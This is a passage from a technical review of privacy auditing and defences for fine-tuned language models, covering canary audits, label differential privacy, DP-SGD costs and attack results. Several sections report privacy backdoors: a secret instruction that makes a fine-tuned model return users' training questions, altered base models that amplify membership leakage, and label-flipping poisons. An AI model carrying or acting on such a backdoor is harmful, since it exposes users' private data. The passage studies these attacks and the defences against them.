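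Mitchell and colleagues trained the smaller model using DP-SGD with a noise multiplier of only about 0.004. Even on the optimistic assumption that each record took part in training five times, the proved μ was about 572, which offers no protection. Each canary appeared once. Some of the new canaries reached a measured μ of 1.35, the level at which an attacker finds 75% of members while wrongly identifying 25% of non-members as members, but none of the five older kinds did. An organisation that had used only the older kinds could have concluded that this amount of noise was enough.

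Their μ is the highest value over many thresholds, so it is better for comparing canaries than for refuting a precise claim. It still shows how far passing a test is from having a guarantee. They advise developers to use a formal method such as DP-SGD as well as an audit.

Some organisations try to avoid the risk by publishing only text that the fine-tuned model has written. Mitchell and colleagues also audited this approach by generating 100,000 emails, fine-tuning a second model on them, and testing that model for the original canaries. The second model leaked less than the first, but they could still recognise many canaries and reconstruct parts of some.

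### Repeated phone numbers and email addresses

In *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026) tested whether an attacker could make a model write out a secret. They used low-rank adapters to fine-tune four language models of 1 to 2 billion parameters on about 83,000 examples. The data contained 800 email addresses and phone numbers as canaries, each repeated between 1 and 50 times. The attacker knew the text before the secret and succeeded if the secret appeared in the model's answer.

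| Model | Secrets extracted after 10 repeats, ordinary training | After 50 repeats, clipping only | After 50 repeats, DP-SGD at ε = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 64% | 100% | 0% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 88% | Over half | 0% |
| Gemma-3-1B | Near 0% | 83% | 0% |
| VaultGemma-1B | Under 7% | About 45% | 0% |

Clipping alone delayed extraction in two of the models but did not reliably prevent it. For Gemma-3-1B, it raised the share of secrets extracted after 50 repeats from 62% to 83%. When noise was added to clipping, the attacker recovered none of the 800 secrets from any model in any of three training runs, even with ten attempts at each. The attacker also recovered nothing in a smaller set of tests at ε = 3 and ε = 8, and a membership test did no better than guessing.

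The guarantee does not explain why repeated secrets were protected. If ε = 5 protects one training example, the general rule for groups gives ε = 250 for a phone number that appears in 50 of them, which is too weak to be useful. The noise still stopped this attack, but a stronger one might succeed, and Noor and colleagues say that zero extractions do not show that extraction is impossible. Their canaries resembled ordinary records, and each training step used only about 0.08% of the examples. Pradhan and colleagues had already found that input canaries were much weaker when each step used 6.25%.

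The membership score was little better than chance at predicting which secrets in the training data the attacker could extract (an AUC of 0.54). A simple loss score did somewhat better, at 0.69. A hospital that wants to know whether its model will repeat a patient's phone number therefore has to try to extract phone numbers from it.

Noor and colleagues and Mitchell and colleagues both compared canaries that were in the data with canaries that were not. Neither audit measured how well an attacker could tell which of two diagnoses a note carried. A hospital could adapt the one-run method to measure this by putting every canary note into the data and tossing a coin to choose each one's diagnosis. Pradhan and colleagues suggest combining their replacements with one-run audits to save computation, but expect the resulting audit might be weaker.

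## Differential privacy for labels only

Label DP protects the labels in a dataset but not the features. A hospital might use it to hide its patients' diagnoses when it doesn't need to hide who the patients are or what else their notes contain. Label DP applies the differential privacy inequality only to pairs of datasets that differ in the label of one record, with (x, y) in one and (x, y′) in the other. This is substitute adjacency with the features held fixed, so a procedure that satisfies DP under substitution also satisfies label DP with the same ε and δ.

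The reverse is not true. A program that published every note with only the diagnosis field deleted would satisfy label DP with ε = 0, but anyone could see who the patients were. Label DP therefore gives no membership privacy. The immunotherapy model's training data contains only cancer patients, so label DP would hide who responded to treatment but not who has cancer.

### When features can count as public

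It is reasonable to assume that features are public when the attacker already has them, as in online advertising and recommendation services. Ghazi, Golowich and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Learning with Label Differential Privacy*, give the further example of surveys, where revealing a person's age may be harmless but revealing her income is not. Kalemaj, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Observational Auditing of Label Privacy*, argue for treating labels separately on practical grounds, since a developer can leave a sensitive feature out of a model but cannot do supervised training without labels.

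Clinical notes poorly fit the assumption that only the labels are sensitive. The notes are themselves confidential, and they often mention the diagnosis. Label DP protects the separate field that holds the diagnosis, but not the sentence in the note that repeats it.

Full differential privacy can also protect labels better than label DP if the attacker doesn't know the features. Wu and colleagues explain this with CIFAR-10. Someone who has never seen a photograph can guess its class correctly 10% of the time, and seeing it raises that to more than 80%. A model with label DP might leak the photograph and so allow the more accurate guess, while full DP limits that leak too.

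### Randomised response

The oldest method predates differential privacy. Stanley Warner proposed randomised response in 1965 to help survey researchers get honest answers to awkward questions. Applied to training data, it replaces some labels at random before training starts. With K possible labels, the software keeps the true one with probability

e^ε / (e^ε + K − 1)

and otherwise picks one of the others, each with equal probability. Any given output is at most e^ε times as likely under one true label as under another, so the method satisfies label DP with δ = 0.

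With two labels and ε = 1, the software keeps the true label with probability 0.73. With ten labels, that probability is 0.69 at ε = 3 and 0.23 at ε = 1, so at ε = 1 more than three quarters of the training labels would be wrong.

Suppose an attacker is 90% sure from a woman's note that her label is depression rather than bipolar disorder, and then sees her noisy label at ε = 1. If the noisy label is depression, the odds rise from 9 to 1 to about 24 to 1, and the attacker becomes 96% sure. If it is bipolar disorder, the odds fall to 3.3 to 1, and the attacker becomes 77% sure. In both cases the attacker's best guess is still depression. A model trained on the noisy labels can't reveal more about her label than the noisy labels themselves would.

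For the same reason, no later use of the randomised labels can weaken the guarantee. The hospital can train for any number of passes, with any software and from any base model. Even malicious training code can't reveal more about a label than ε allows, if it never receives the true labels. But if the hospital chooses its learning rate by checking predictions against the true diagnoses, it uses those diagnoses a second time, and the guarantee doesn't cover that use.

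As with any record-level guarantee, a patient with several notes is less well protected if the software randomises the same diagnosis separately in each. The hospital can avoid this by randomising the diagnosis once and copying the result to all her notes.

### Adding prior knowledge

Most of the wrong labels that randomised response produces are implausible. With ten possible diagnoses, for example, it may label a note about low mood as a broken wrist. Ghazi and colleagues' method, RRWithPrior, produces fewer implausible labels. It ranks the labels by how likely they are given the features, then runs randomised response on only the k most likely. If the true label isn't one of those k, the method picks one of them at random.

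The software chooses k to maximise the chance of outputting the true label, which is

e^ε / (e^ε + k − 1) × (total prior probability of the k most likely labels).

Suppose ε is 1 and the prior gives depression 60%, bipolar disorder 30% and eight other diagnoses 1.25% each. The chance of outputting the true label is 60% with k = 1, 66% with k = 2 and 53% with k = 3, so the software uses k = 2. Ordinary randomised response would output the true label only 23% of the time. Ghazi and colleagues prove that no method with the same ε and prior can output the true label more often than one that chooses k this way.

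The drawback is that a patient with one of the eight rarer diagnoses always gets a wrong label, so the model has little chance of learning those diagnoses. If the prior puts nearly all its probability on one label, the software sets k = 1 and gives every record that label, whatever its true label. This happened at ε = 2 and below when Wu and colleagues applied the method to advertising clicks, where about 97% of the labels are "no click". The software labelled every record "no click", so the model had nothing to learn.

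A hospital without a good prior can build one in stages. It splits its records into parts, randomises the labels of the first part in the ordinary way, and trains a model on that part. The model's predictions serve as the prior for the second part, and the hospital then trains on both parts. The hospital randomises each label only once, so the stages do not increase ε.

### Votes and repeated guesses

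*Antipodes of Label Differential Privacy* (Malek, Mironov and colleagues, 2021) proposes two other methods. One of them, ALIBI, writes a label as a list of zeros with a single 1 in the position of the true class. It then adds Laplace noise of scale 2/ε to every entry, which satisfies label DP because changing the label changes two entries by 1 each. During training, ALIBI uses Bayes' rule to combine the noisy list with the model's current prediction into a probability for each label, and trains the model on those probabilities. It repeats this calculation as the model's predictions improve, which uses no more of the privacy budget because the noisy list stays the same.

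PATE-FM instead trains many "teacher" models, each on a separate share of the labels but with access to all the features, which are public. The teachers then vote on labels for some of the records, 250 to 500 in the CIFAR-10 tests and 1,000 to 9,400 in the CIFAR-100 tests. PATE-FM adds noise to the vote count and releases the winning label only if enough teachers agree. One patient's label can influence only one teacher, so it can change only one vote per record. A "student" model learns from the released labels and all the unlabelled records.

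The table compares the three methods on photographs. The networks differ somewhat, so small differences in accuracy mean little.

| Method | CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | CIFAR-100 (100 classes) |
|---|---|---|
| Two-stage training | 63.7% at ε = 1; 86.1% at ε = 2; 94.5% at ε = 8 | 28.7% at ε = 3; 74.1% at ε = 8 |
| ALIBI | 71.0% at ε = 1; 84.2% at ε = 2.1; 94.0% at ε = 8 | 55.0% at ε = 3; 74.4% at ε = 8 |
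| PATE-FM | 73.4% at ε = 0.18; 86.9% at ε = 0.29; 93.7% at ε = 1.6 | 30.5% at ε = 7.9; 69.9% at ε = 715 |

Without privacy, such networks reach about 95% on CIFAR-10 and 76% to 79% on CIFAR-100. The best CIFAR-10 result that Ghazi and colleagues could find for a method that protects whole records was 69.3% at ε = 3. That ε is for adding or removing a record. The equivalent ε for changing a label would be higher, so label DP's lead in this comparison is real.

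PATE-FM is by far the best method on CIFAR-10 but performs badly with 100 classes. Each teacher needs more labels to tell 100 classes apart, so the best CIFAR-100 model had only 20 teachers, compared with 200 or 800 for CIFAR-10. With so few votes, noise can more easily change the result. PATE-FM also used 1,000 to 1,500 times as much computation as ALIBI, and it relies on a technique for learning from unlabelled images that has no ready equivalent for most other types of data.

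The values of ε for ALIBI and PATE-FM leave out the cost of tuning the settings on private data.

Results on film ratings suggest that the benefit extends beyond images. On a million ratings from MovieLens, two-stage training at ε = 3 had a typical error of 0.89 stars, compared with 0.87 without privacy. An earlier method that protected whole records had an error of 0.915 even at ε of 10 or more.

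### Very small ε

Randomised response works poorly when ε is well below 1. With ten possible labels and ε = 0.5, it makes more than 84% of the labels wrong. *LabelDP-Pro* (Ghazi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) returns to DP-SGD for this case, because DP-SGD's noise grows more slowly as ε shrinks, and uses the public features to remove some of that noise.

At each step, DP-SGD produces a noisy average gradient. The software takes another batch of records and computes the gradient each record would give under every possible label, which requires no private information. The true average gradient should lie close to some weighted average of these candidates, whereas the noise points in all directions. The software therefore replaces the noisy gradient with the nearest weighted average of the candidates.

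| ε | Best of four label-randomising methods | DP-SGD | LabelDP-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10.0% | 24.6% | 27.0% |
| 0.2 | 17.9% | 29.8% | 30.8% |
| 0.5 | 35.8% | 36.9% | 40.2% |
| 1 | 60.9% | 43.5% | 44.8% |

These are accuracies on CIFAR-10, where random guessing gives 10%. The ε for the last two columns comes from Google's accounting library, which assumes add/remove adjacency by default. If the researchers kept that default, the ε for changing a label would be roughly twice as large. The LabelDP-Pro result at 0.5 would then belong in the row for ε = 1, where randomising labels works better, but LabelDP-Pro would keep its advantage at 0.1.

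The test more relevant to fine-tuning started from a network pretrained on the pictures without labels. At ε = 0.05, a classifier trained on that network's representations reached 85.5% with LabelDP-Pro and 85.1% with ordinary DP-SGD. When the representations are good, giving up protection for the pictures gains almost nothing at this ε. However, the network was pretrained on the same pictures without any privacy, so the DP-SGD figure doesn't represent full protection of the pictures. A hospital that starts from a public base model would not have that problem and should try ordinary DP-SGD before settling for label DP.

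Small values of ε also matter when one person contributes many labels. In a test on advertising data with ten records per user and a total ε of 1 for each user, randomised response could use an ε of only 0.1 for each label. Its AUC for predicting purchases was 0.605, compared with 0.712 for DP-SGD, 0.768 for LabelDP-Pro and 0.824 without privacy.

### Accurate guesses at any ε

Wu and colleagues prove that label DP can't stop an attacker from using a good model to predict the training labels. For any ε and δ above zero, however small, label DP guarantees no limit below 100% on the share of training labels that an attacker gets right.

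Their proof uses a simple dataset with two kinds of record, where all records of the first kind have one label and all records of the second kind have the other. Suppose there are 10,000 records of each kind and the hospital applies randomised response at ε = 0.1. Each label has only a 52.5% chance of staying unchanged, so a single noisy label reveals almost nothing about the true one. But about 5,250 of the 10,000 noisy labels in each group will be correct, with a standard deviation of 50. A model that learns the majority label in each group will be wrong about a group less than once in a million attempts, and otherwise it will predict every patient's true label.

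Wu and colleagues also measured how well this attack worked on models trained on CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.1.

| Training method | Accuracy on new pictures | Accuracy on the protected training labels |
|---|---|---|
| Randomised response, prior from other kinds of picture | 87.6% | 86.9% |
| Randomised response, prior from similar pictures | 66.3% | 66.3% |
| PATE-FM | 18.6% | 18.6% |
| Randomised response, no prior | 15.5% | 15.8% |
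| ALIBI | 13.6% | 13.9% |

An attacker could recover 87% of the labels despite a very strict privacy guarantee, but only the methods with prior knowledge allowed this. The attacker did no better on the training pictures than on new ones, so people whose labels the hospital had never used were just as exposed.

Wu and colleagues conclude that the right measure is not total accuracy but the attacker's advantage over the best possible prediction from the features alone. To see why label DP limits it, replace the woman's label with a fixed one before training. The attacker's answer can then no longer depend on her real label, so it can't beat the best guess from her note. Label DP limits how much this replacement can change the probability of any answer, and the advantage is therefore at most

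1 − 2(1 − δ)/(1 + e^ε).

With δ = 0, this is 5 percentage points at ε = 0.1, 46 points at ε = 1 and 96 points at ε = 4. The proof assumes that each person's label depends only on her own features. This assumption would fail for an inherited disease, because her brother's label gives information about hers that her note may not contain.

The workshop paper *On the Pitfalls of Label Differential Privacy* (2021) argues that label DP's guarantee is much weaker than it looks, because an attacker can use the features to "un-noise" the labels. It links the privacy loss to how much the distributions for positive and negative labels differ, and concludes that label DP is strong exactly where no good classifier exists. On this view, a hospital can't have both a useful model and private labels, although it can improve the trade-off by choosing which features to make public.

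The two sides agree on the mathematics but disagree about whether an accurate prediction from public features counts as a loss of privacy. The advantage is the better measure of what a patient risks by letting the hospital use her label, since the model could still predict the label if she withheld it. But the pitfalls paper's objection is valid for a hospital that publishes its notes because it has label DP for the diagnoses. That hospital has given the insurer both the features and a model to apply to them, and ε doesn't measure the effect of either disclosure.

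A small advantage may also mean that the model has learned nothing. On the advertising data, none of the label DP models that Wu and colleagues trained at ε = 2 and below predicted clicks better than a constant guess of about 3% for everyone. In *Label Differential Privacy and Private Training Data Release* (2023), Busa-Fekete, Munoz Medina and colleagues try to improve the balance between privacy and accuracy by replacing some training examples with synthetic ones, which works much better if the synthetic data are realistic.

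### Measuring what labels reveal

Wu and colleagues' limit is often far above what an attacker can gain. For randomised response with two labels, Busa-Fekete and colleagues worked out the exact advantage. If p is the probability of the less likely label given a person's features, the advantage is

p − 1/(1 + e^ε),

or zero if that is negative. At ε = 1, the second term is 0.27. The woman with a 10% chance of bipolar disorder therefore adds nothing to the attacker's accuracy, because no single noisy label can change the best guess about her. Someone whose two diagnoses are equally likely adds 23 percentage points. In one of their datasets the average advantage at ε = 1 was 0.00095, or about one extra correct label per thousand people, compared with the general limit of 0.46.

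Under label DP with δ = 0, the attacker's odds can change by at most a factor of e^ε, which is why the 90% belief above could only become 96% or 77%. Advertising systems sometimes put people into random groups and reveal only the share of buyers in each, which provides no such limit. If 3% of people buy, 78% of groups of eight contain no buyers, and the report for such a group reveals all eight labels with certainty. When Busa-Fekete and colleagues compared methods that produced equally useful models, grouping and randomised response gave the attacker a similar average advantage, but grouping exposed some people's labels completely.

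These measures require an estimate of what the attacker could already guess from the features. Kalemaj and colleagues point out that they are also practical only for simple methods. They don't give a lower bound on ε either. To audit a trained network, Malek and colleagues changed 1,000 training labels to random wrong ones. For each record, the attacker had to decide which of two wrong labels was used in training. The features don't indicate which one was used, so an attacker who learned nothing from the model would be right half the time.

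In the audit, PATE-FM appeared to leak less than ALIBI, the reverse of what their proven ε values suggested. PATE-FM's most accurate CIFAR-100 model had a proven ε of 715 but a measured ε between 0.4 and 1.0. An ALIBI model of similar accuracy had a proven ε of 6.3 and a measured ε between 2.8 and 3.5. PATE-FM may well leak less in practice, but a stronger attack could raise its measured ε, while ALIBI's proven bound of 6.3 holds against every attack.

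Changing labels damages the training data and requires access to the training process. In work first released in November 2025, Kalemaj and colleagues avoid both problems by leaving the data unchanged and running the whole test after training.

1. The auditor obtains a reference model that has not seen the labels under test, such as an earlier version of the same model.
2. For each record, the auditor tosses a coin and shows the attacker either the true training label or a fake one, which the auditor draws from the reference model's predicted probabilities.
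3. The attacker compares the probability that each model gives to the label shown. A higher probability from the audited model suggests that the label is real. The score gives extra weight to labels that the reference model finds unlikely.
4. The attacker guesses only where the evidence is strongest, and the auditor converts the number of correct guesses into a lower bound on ε.

| Proven ε | Measured ε, CIFAR-10 | Measured ε, advertising clicks |
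|---|---|---|
| No privacy | 2.1 to 2.5 | 1.3 to 1.6 |
| 10 (CIFAR-10) or 8 (clicks) | 1.9 to 2.2 | 1.3 to 1.5 |
| 1 | 0.4 to 0.9 | 0.3 to 0.6 |
| 0.1 | Not tested | 0.06 |

Each range covers several training methods. The measured values fall as the guarantee gets stricter, but they are nearly the same at ε = 10 as without privacy. The test performed about as well as a simple membership attack on these datasets. On a model trained without privacy to classify the sentiment of tweets, it measured an ε of 2.3, compared with 0.7 for that membership attack and 2.5 for a stronger one.

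If the reference model's fake labels are easy to recognise, the attacker can succeed without learning anything from the audited model, and the audit overstates the leakage. A correction exists, but in a test on synthetic data it reduced the measured ε almost to zero once the fake labels' probabilities were off by one percentage point. Kalemaj and colleagues therefore suggest using the best available reference model and assuming that its error is zero. They also reported the highest ε over 100 different numbers of guesses, the same selection problem that Dorseuil and colleagues found in other audits. Fixing the number of guesses in advance lowered ε on CIFAR-10 only slightly.

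Their audit also uses an add/remove version of label DP, which compares training on the true label with training on a label guessed from the features. The ε for swapping one particular diagnosis for another can be higher.

### Preferences and survey answers

For language models, researchers have applied label DP mainly to human preferences. Developers show a person a prompt and two responses and ask which is better, then train the model to produce responses that people prefer. The prompt and responses are the features x, and the choice is the label y. The choice can reveal the person's political or religious views.

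*Differentially Private Reward Estimation with Preference Feedback* (2023) analysed how much label DP reduces accuracy when a developer uses people's choices between responses to estimate a score for each response, but tested the theory only on synthetic data. In *Offline and Online KL-Regularized RLHF under Differential Privacy* (2025), each person's choice is randomised before she discloses it, so she doesn't have to trust even the developer. *Private Direct Preference Optimization for LLM Alignment* (2026) reports results comparable to ordinary training for several families of language models under a strict privacy guarantee for preferences. The guarantee applies to each choice separately, and the paper leaves protection for a whole person to later work. If each choice had ε = 1, someone who compared 1,000 pairs of responses would have a total ε of 1,000.

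*Privacy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Decoupled Reward Modeling* (2026) points out that much of this research treats prompts and responses as public. That is reasonable if the developer wrote the prompts, but not if they come from users' conversations. Zhang and colleagues' backdoor recovered such queries word for word, and label DP would not stop it. Developers who want to protect the prompt, the responses and the choice together usually use DP-SGD.

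Survey data suits label privacy better, because the questionnaire is public and only the answers are private. *Differential Privacy Protected Preference Alignment on Survey Derived Data* (2026) trained language models to predict answers to the World Values Survey, which asks people in many countries about politics, religion and gender roles. Simple methods that add noise to the answers outperformed DP-SGD. This agrees with the CIFAR-10 results at ε = 1 and above, but DP-SGD was also protecting the questions, which didn't need it. Each respondent answers many questions, so here too a guarantee for a single answer is much weaker for the respondent's full set of answers.

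## Defences in practice and what they cost

DP-SGD limits what any attacker can learn about a record, even an attacker who has poisoned the data or altered the base model. It also makes the hospital's model less accurate and increases the computing time needed to train it. Other defences have smaller drawbacks but set no such limit, so the evidence for each comes only from the attacks that researchers have tried.

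### Adapters, large batches and computing time

DP-SGD adds noise to the gradient of every trainable weight, so the total noise grows with the number of trainable weights. Clipping limits the length of each record's gradient to C, however many weights there are. For the 4,096 by 4,096 matrix in the earlier example, the noise from one step has a length of about 4,096σC. For the rank-8 adapters it is about 256σC, a sixteenth of that.

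Training fewer weights does not always give a better model, though. In *Can Differentially Private Fine-tuning LLMs Protect Against Privacy Attacks?*, Du, Liu and Cao (2025) compared four ways of fine-tuning GPT-2 models with differential privacy. Full fine-tuning gave the best balance between privacy and quality, and LoRA preserved quality best among the methods that train only a few weights. Prefix-tuning, which trains a short list of artificial tokens for every layer, lost so much quality that Du, Liu and Cao advise against combining it with differential privacy. They suspect that noise does more harm when the adaptation depends on a small set of numbers. They still expect many developers to choose adapters, because full fine-tuning of a large model takes so much computation.

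Large batches help because the software adds noise once per step and then divides by the batch size. With σ = 1 and C = 1, the noise in each coordinate of the average gradient has a standard deviation of 0.02 for a batch of 50 and 0.0005 for a batch of 2,000. Larger batches also use each record more often, so the hospital has to raise σ to keep the same ε, but up to a point the noise in the average still falls. The hospital also needs enough records to fill such batches and has to compute many more gradients.

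Clipping also adds time and memory, because the software has to process every record's gradient separately. *Large Language Models Can Be Strong Differentially Private Learners* (2021) introduced ghost clipping, which limits each record's influence without storing its full gradient. Du and colleagues used a later method that also avoids a second pass through the network. In a test on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, Zhang and colleagues found that DP-SGD took about 1.5 times as much time and memory as ordinary training.

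### Accuracy at a stated ε

DP fine-tuning became practical for language models in 2021. In *Differentially Private Fine-tuning of Language Models*, Yu, Naik and colleagues (2021) found that it lowered the score on a standard test of whether one sentence follows from another by only 2.4 percentage points. They also found that larger models handled the noise better. On a task that involved turning data into sentences, the smallest GPT-2 model scored 38.5 and the largest 43.8 at ε = 6.8, compared with 48.1 without privacy.

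Later tests on harder tasks show larger losses.

| Model and measure | ε | What ε protects | Without DP | With DP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-Large, sentence test (Yu and colleagues) | 6.7 | One example | 90.2% | 87.8% |
| GPT-J 6B, correct claims about science (Ramesh and colleagues) | 8 | One passage of 512 tokens | 56.1% | 53.5% |
| GPT-J 6B, correct claims about AI products (Ramesh and colleagues) | 8 | One passage of 512 tokens | 37.7% | 31.6% |
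| Llama-3.1-8B, mathematics problems (Zhang and colleagues) | 8 | One example | 14.0% | 2.2% |
| GPT-2, perplexity on emails, lower is better (Chua and colleagues) | 8 | All emails from one sender | 19.5 | 28.5 |

The two rows on GPT-J come from *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues, 2026). The researchers used LoRA to fine-tune GPT-J on about 20,000 Wikipedia articles, including 355 that appeared after GPT-J's original training. They asked the fine-tuned model to write articles on those 355 subjects, and a second language model checked each claim against the real article.

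Before fine-tuning, 52.1% of GPT-J's claims about science were correct. Ordinary fine-tuning added 4.0 points, and fine-tuning with differential privacy at ε = 8 added 1.4. For the AI products, most of which did not exist when GPT-J was built, the score before fine-tuning was 32.9%. Ordinary fine-tuning added 4.8 points, and fine-tuning at ε = 16 added 0.9. At ε = 8 the score fell slightly below 32.9%, which may be chance.

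Differential privacy is meant to cause some of this loss. DP-SGD does not distinguish a fact that appears in one record from a patient's secret, and Ramesh and colleagues found that a fact had to recur several times before a private model learned it. The private model wrote false facts in place of the missing ones. When people checked the better articles, they found support in the source for 54% of the ordinary model's claims and 32% of those made by the private model at ε = 16.

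Perplexity, the usual measure of quality in this research, did not reveal the problem, because the private models often had lower (better) perplexity than the ordinary one while getting more facts wrong. A hospital that wants a tool to summarise notes should therefore check the summaries themselves for errors. Choosing a diagnosis from a fixed list is closer to Yu and colleagues' sentence test, where performance dropped only slightly.

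The choice of adapter method can matter about as much as the privacy budget. *Rethinking LoRA for Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning in Large Models* (2026) compared several ways of training adapters with noise across many participants. On a test of whether a text answers a question, the paper's method scored 89.2% at ε = 2, and two earlier methods scored 87.1% and 87.3%.

Developers could also train the base model with DP, which would protect people whose records were in the original data. Google did this with VaultGemma, a 1-billion-parameter model with ε = 2. Ramesh and colleagues note that it performs about as well on standard tests as GPT-2 XL, a 2019 model.

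Most of these ε values are hard to apply to labels. Du et al. and Zhang et al. report ε for one training example without stating whether that example is removed or replaced in the comparison dataset. If they followed the default in most software, their values are for removal, and the ε for changing a label, such as a diagnosis, is roughly twice as high. Chua et al. state that their ε is for adding or removing everything one person wrote.

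### Attacks on models with a guarantee

Du and colleagues also ran an extraction test on their models. They hid about 90 copies of the sentence "The secret code is hzdh0831" in the training data, making up 0.25% of the samples. Models trained without DP, using either full fine-tuning or LoRA, memorised the code and could write it out. Even at ε = 50, DP greatly reduced this memorisation. As with the repeated phone numbers in Noor and colleagues' tests, the formal guarantee for a single copy can't explain the reduction.

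Du and colleagues ran a membership attack in which they had the model generate text, trained a reference model on that text, and compared how the two models responded to small changes in a target record. On GPT-2 XL, the attack's AUC was 0.978 after full fine-tuning and above 0.8 after LoRA. With DP, it was about 0.58 for every fine-tuning method, and making ε smaller hardly changed it. They suggest that current attacks may be too weak to show the difference.

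A stronger attacker is more successful. In *Benchmarking Empirical Privacy Protection for Adaptations of Large Language Models*, Marek, Rossi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model, whose original training data is public. Their attacker trained a shadow model in the same way as the target, on a different part of the same private data. Without DP, this attack had an average AUC of 1.00 in most settings. The table gives its average AUC with DP.

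| What they trained | Data like the original training data, ε = 8 | The same, ε = 0.1 | Unlike the original data, ε = 8 | The same, ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefix | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.62 |
| LoRA | 0.71 | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.58 |
| All weights | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.59 |
| Last layer | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.66 |

When the attacker had only the public base model for comparison, the average AUC at ε = 8 was between 0.50 and 0.58. An attacker who has similar data is therefore much more dangerous than one who has none.

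The values at ε = 0.1 should be read with caution. If δ is negligible, no membership test can have an AUC above e^ε/(1 + e^ε), which is 0.525 at ε = 0.1. An AUC of 0.75 is therefore impossible if the guarantee holds for the records under attack and members differ from non-members only in having been used in training. Something other than leakage from the target model must have helped the attack, possibly the shadow model, which would make non-members recognisable if it had trained on them. Marek and colleagues also reported the best AUC over a range of attack settings, which raises the figures further.

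The paper concludes that private data leaks more when it resembles the original training data. At ε = 8 the averages support this, at 0.78 for similar data against 0.73 for dissimilar data, but most of that gap comes from prefix-tuning, and the difference is reversed for last-layer training. The results for LoRA are more consistent, with less leakage than full fine-tuning in nearly every comparison.

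### The noise that stopped the question-stealing backdoor

Zhang and colleagues tested DP-SGD against their own attack, in which a secret instruction makes the model return users' questions from the fine-tuning data. They fine-tuned a backdoored Llama model on 5,000 mathematics problems and measured how closely the best of ten answers matched a real problem.

| ε | Best match with a real problem | Accuracy on new problems |
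|---|---|---|
| No DP | 83.0% | 14.0% |
| 100 | 4.2% | 4.6% |
| 50 | 3.7% | 3.6% |
| 16 | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| 8 | 3.0% | 2.2% |
| 4 | 3.0% | 1.2% |

The defence worked, but at ε = 4 the model solved six of 500 problems, compared with 70 without DP. Zhang and colleagues conclude that DP is far from a practical defence here.

That verdict may be too harsh on DP in general. A dataset of 5,000 examples is small for DP-SGD, and Zhang and colleagues give a batch size of 48 for their fine-tuning, which leaves a lot of noise in each step. Ramesh and colleagues, by contrast, added 20,000 articles to their data partly because DP needs large datasets and batches. The low match scores also seem to reflect general damage to the model. In an earlier test on other data, a backdoored model that had hardly memorised the questions could still guess plausible ones, and the best of its ten answers overlapped with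 a real question by 14.3% on average. A score of 3% suggests that the noisy model could no longer write a plausible question. The experiment shows that DP-SGD can stop this attack, but not how much a well-tuned version would degrade the model.

### One guarantee per person

*Mind the Privacy Unit!* (Chua, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tests user-level guarantees on the Enron emails, comparing two ways of giving every sender the same ε. A guarantee for each email would protect senders very unevenly, because half of them had two emails or fewer in the training data and one had 5,049.

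In the first approach, the developer keeps at most k emails from each person and adds enough noise to hide all k together. Raising k keeps more data but requires more noise. With GPT-2 and LoRA, k = 5 worked best at ε = 1 and k = 10 at ε = 8. Keeping each person's longest emails worked slightly better than choosing emails at random.

The second method picks people instead of emails at each training step, then clips one average gradient per person. The developer doesn't have to set a fixed limit on how much of anyone's text to keep. At ε = 3, the best perplexity was about 31 with either method, compared with about 20 for training without privacy on up to ten emails per person.

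*Differential Privacy Regularization* (2024) summarises another comparison, by Charles and others, in which sampling people rather than individual records tended to give stronger privacy guarantees and better models for the same amount of computation. The advantage was clearest under strict privacy or with a large computing budget. A hospital with a few patients who each have hundreds of notes has good reason to try sampling by person first.

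### Capping the loss and stopping early

Label flipping works by giving the target record a very high loss, so one defence that takes little computation is to cap the loss. Tramèr and colleagues scaled any loss above 1 down to 1. If poisons have pushed the probability of a target's correct label down to 1%, its loss is 4.6, and the cap cuts its influence on the weights to about a fifth. The mislabelled copies already have a low loss and keep their full influence, so the target no longer stands out from them.

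With this cap, a single poisoned example still helped the attacker, but adding more made the attack less effective at low false-positive rates. The cap barely weakened the ordinary attack without poisoning. A far stricter cap of 0.001 reduced the ordinary attack almost to guessing, but it also lowered the model's accuracy from 91% to 87%, and poisoning again raised the attacker's success by up to three times.

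Tramèr and colleagues found that the cap, set at 1, had no effect on an untargeted attack in which a partner supplies half the data and gives all of it the same label. Stricter limits severely damaged the poisoned model's accuracy.

Capping the loss is also a weaker version of the clipping in DP-SGD. The two are equivalent only if the values inside the network stay within known bounds. Someone who supplies the base model can break that condition by including a unit with a very large output, which gives a record a large gradient even when its loss is small. Neither capping the loss nor clipping gradients provides a differential privacy guarantee without added noise.

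Chen and colleagues tried three other defences against wrong-label poisons on CIFAR-10. The first, early stopping, ends training when the loss on held-out data has not improved for three passes. The second, regularisation, adds a penalty for large weights. The third was DP-SGD with ε of about 3.1, calculated with TensorFlow's tool, which assumes add/remove adjacency. These are the results for VGG16, one of their networks.

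| Training on poisoned data | Attack AUC | Accuracy on new pictures |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 0.90 | 78% |
| Early stopping | 0.57 | 80% |
| Regularisation | 0.53 | 80% |
| DP-SGD | 0.53 | 69% |

In these results, regularisation protects as well as DP-SGD without reducing accuracy. But the attacker used a simple confidence score without shadow models, so the test can't show how the defences compare against a likelihood-ratio attack. Early stopping also has a known weakness, because the altered base model in *PreCurious* can delay the stopping point.

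### Adapters, rounded weights and hidden probabilities

Adapters and rounded weights, which many developers use to save memory, can also weaken a privacy backdoor. Wen and colleagues tested several such techniques on their altered GPT-Neo-125M, with personal details as the targets. QLoRA applies LoRA to a base model with 4-bit or 8-bit weights. Neftune adds random noise to the model's representation of each word during training.

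| What the victim does | Members found at a 1% false-positive rate, ordinary base model | The same, altered base model |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 4.9% | 87.4% |
| Neftune | 4.8% | 72.5% |
| LoRA | 2.0% | 32.6% |
| 8-bit QLoRA | 1.8% | 6.5% |
| 4-bit QLoRA | 1.6% | 4.9% |
| Rounds the finished model to 8 bits | 4.9% | 69.6% |
| Rounds the finished model to 4 bits | 4.5% | 15.0% |
| Adds a watermark to the output | 4.8% | 71.3% |
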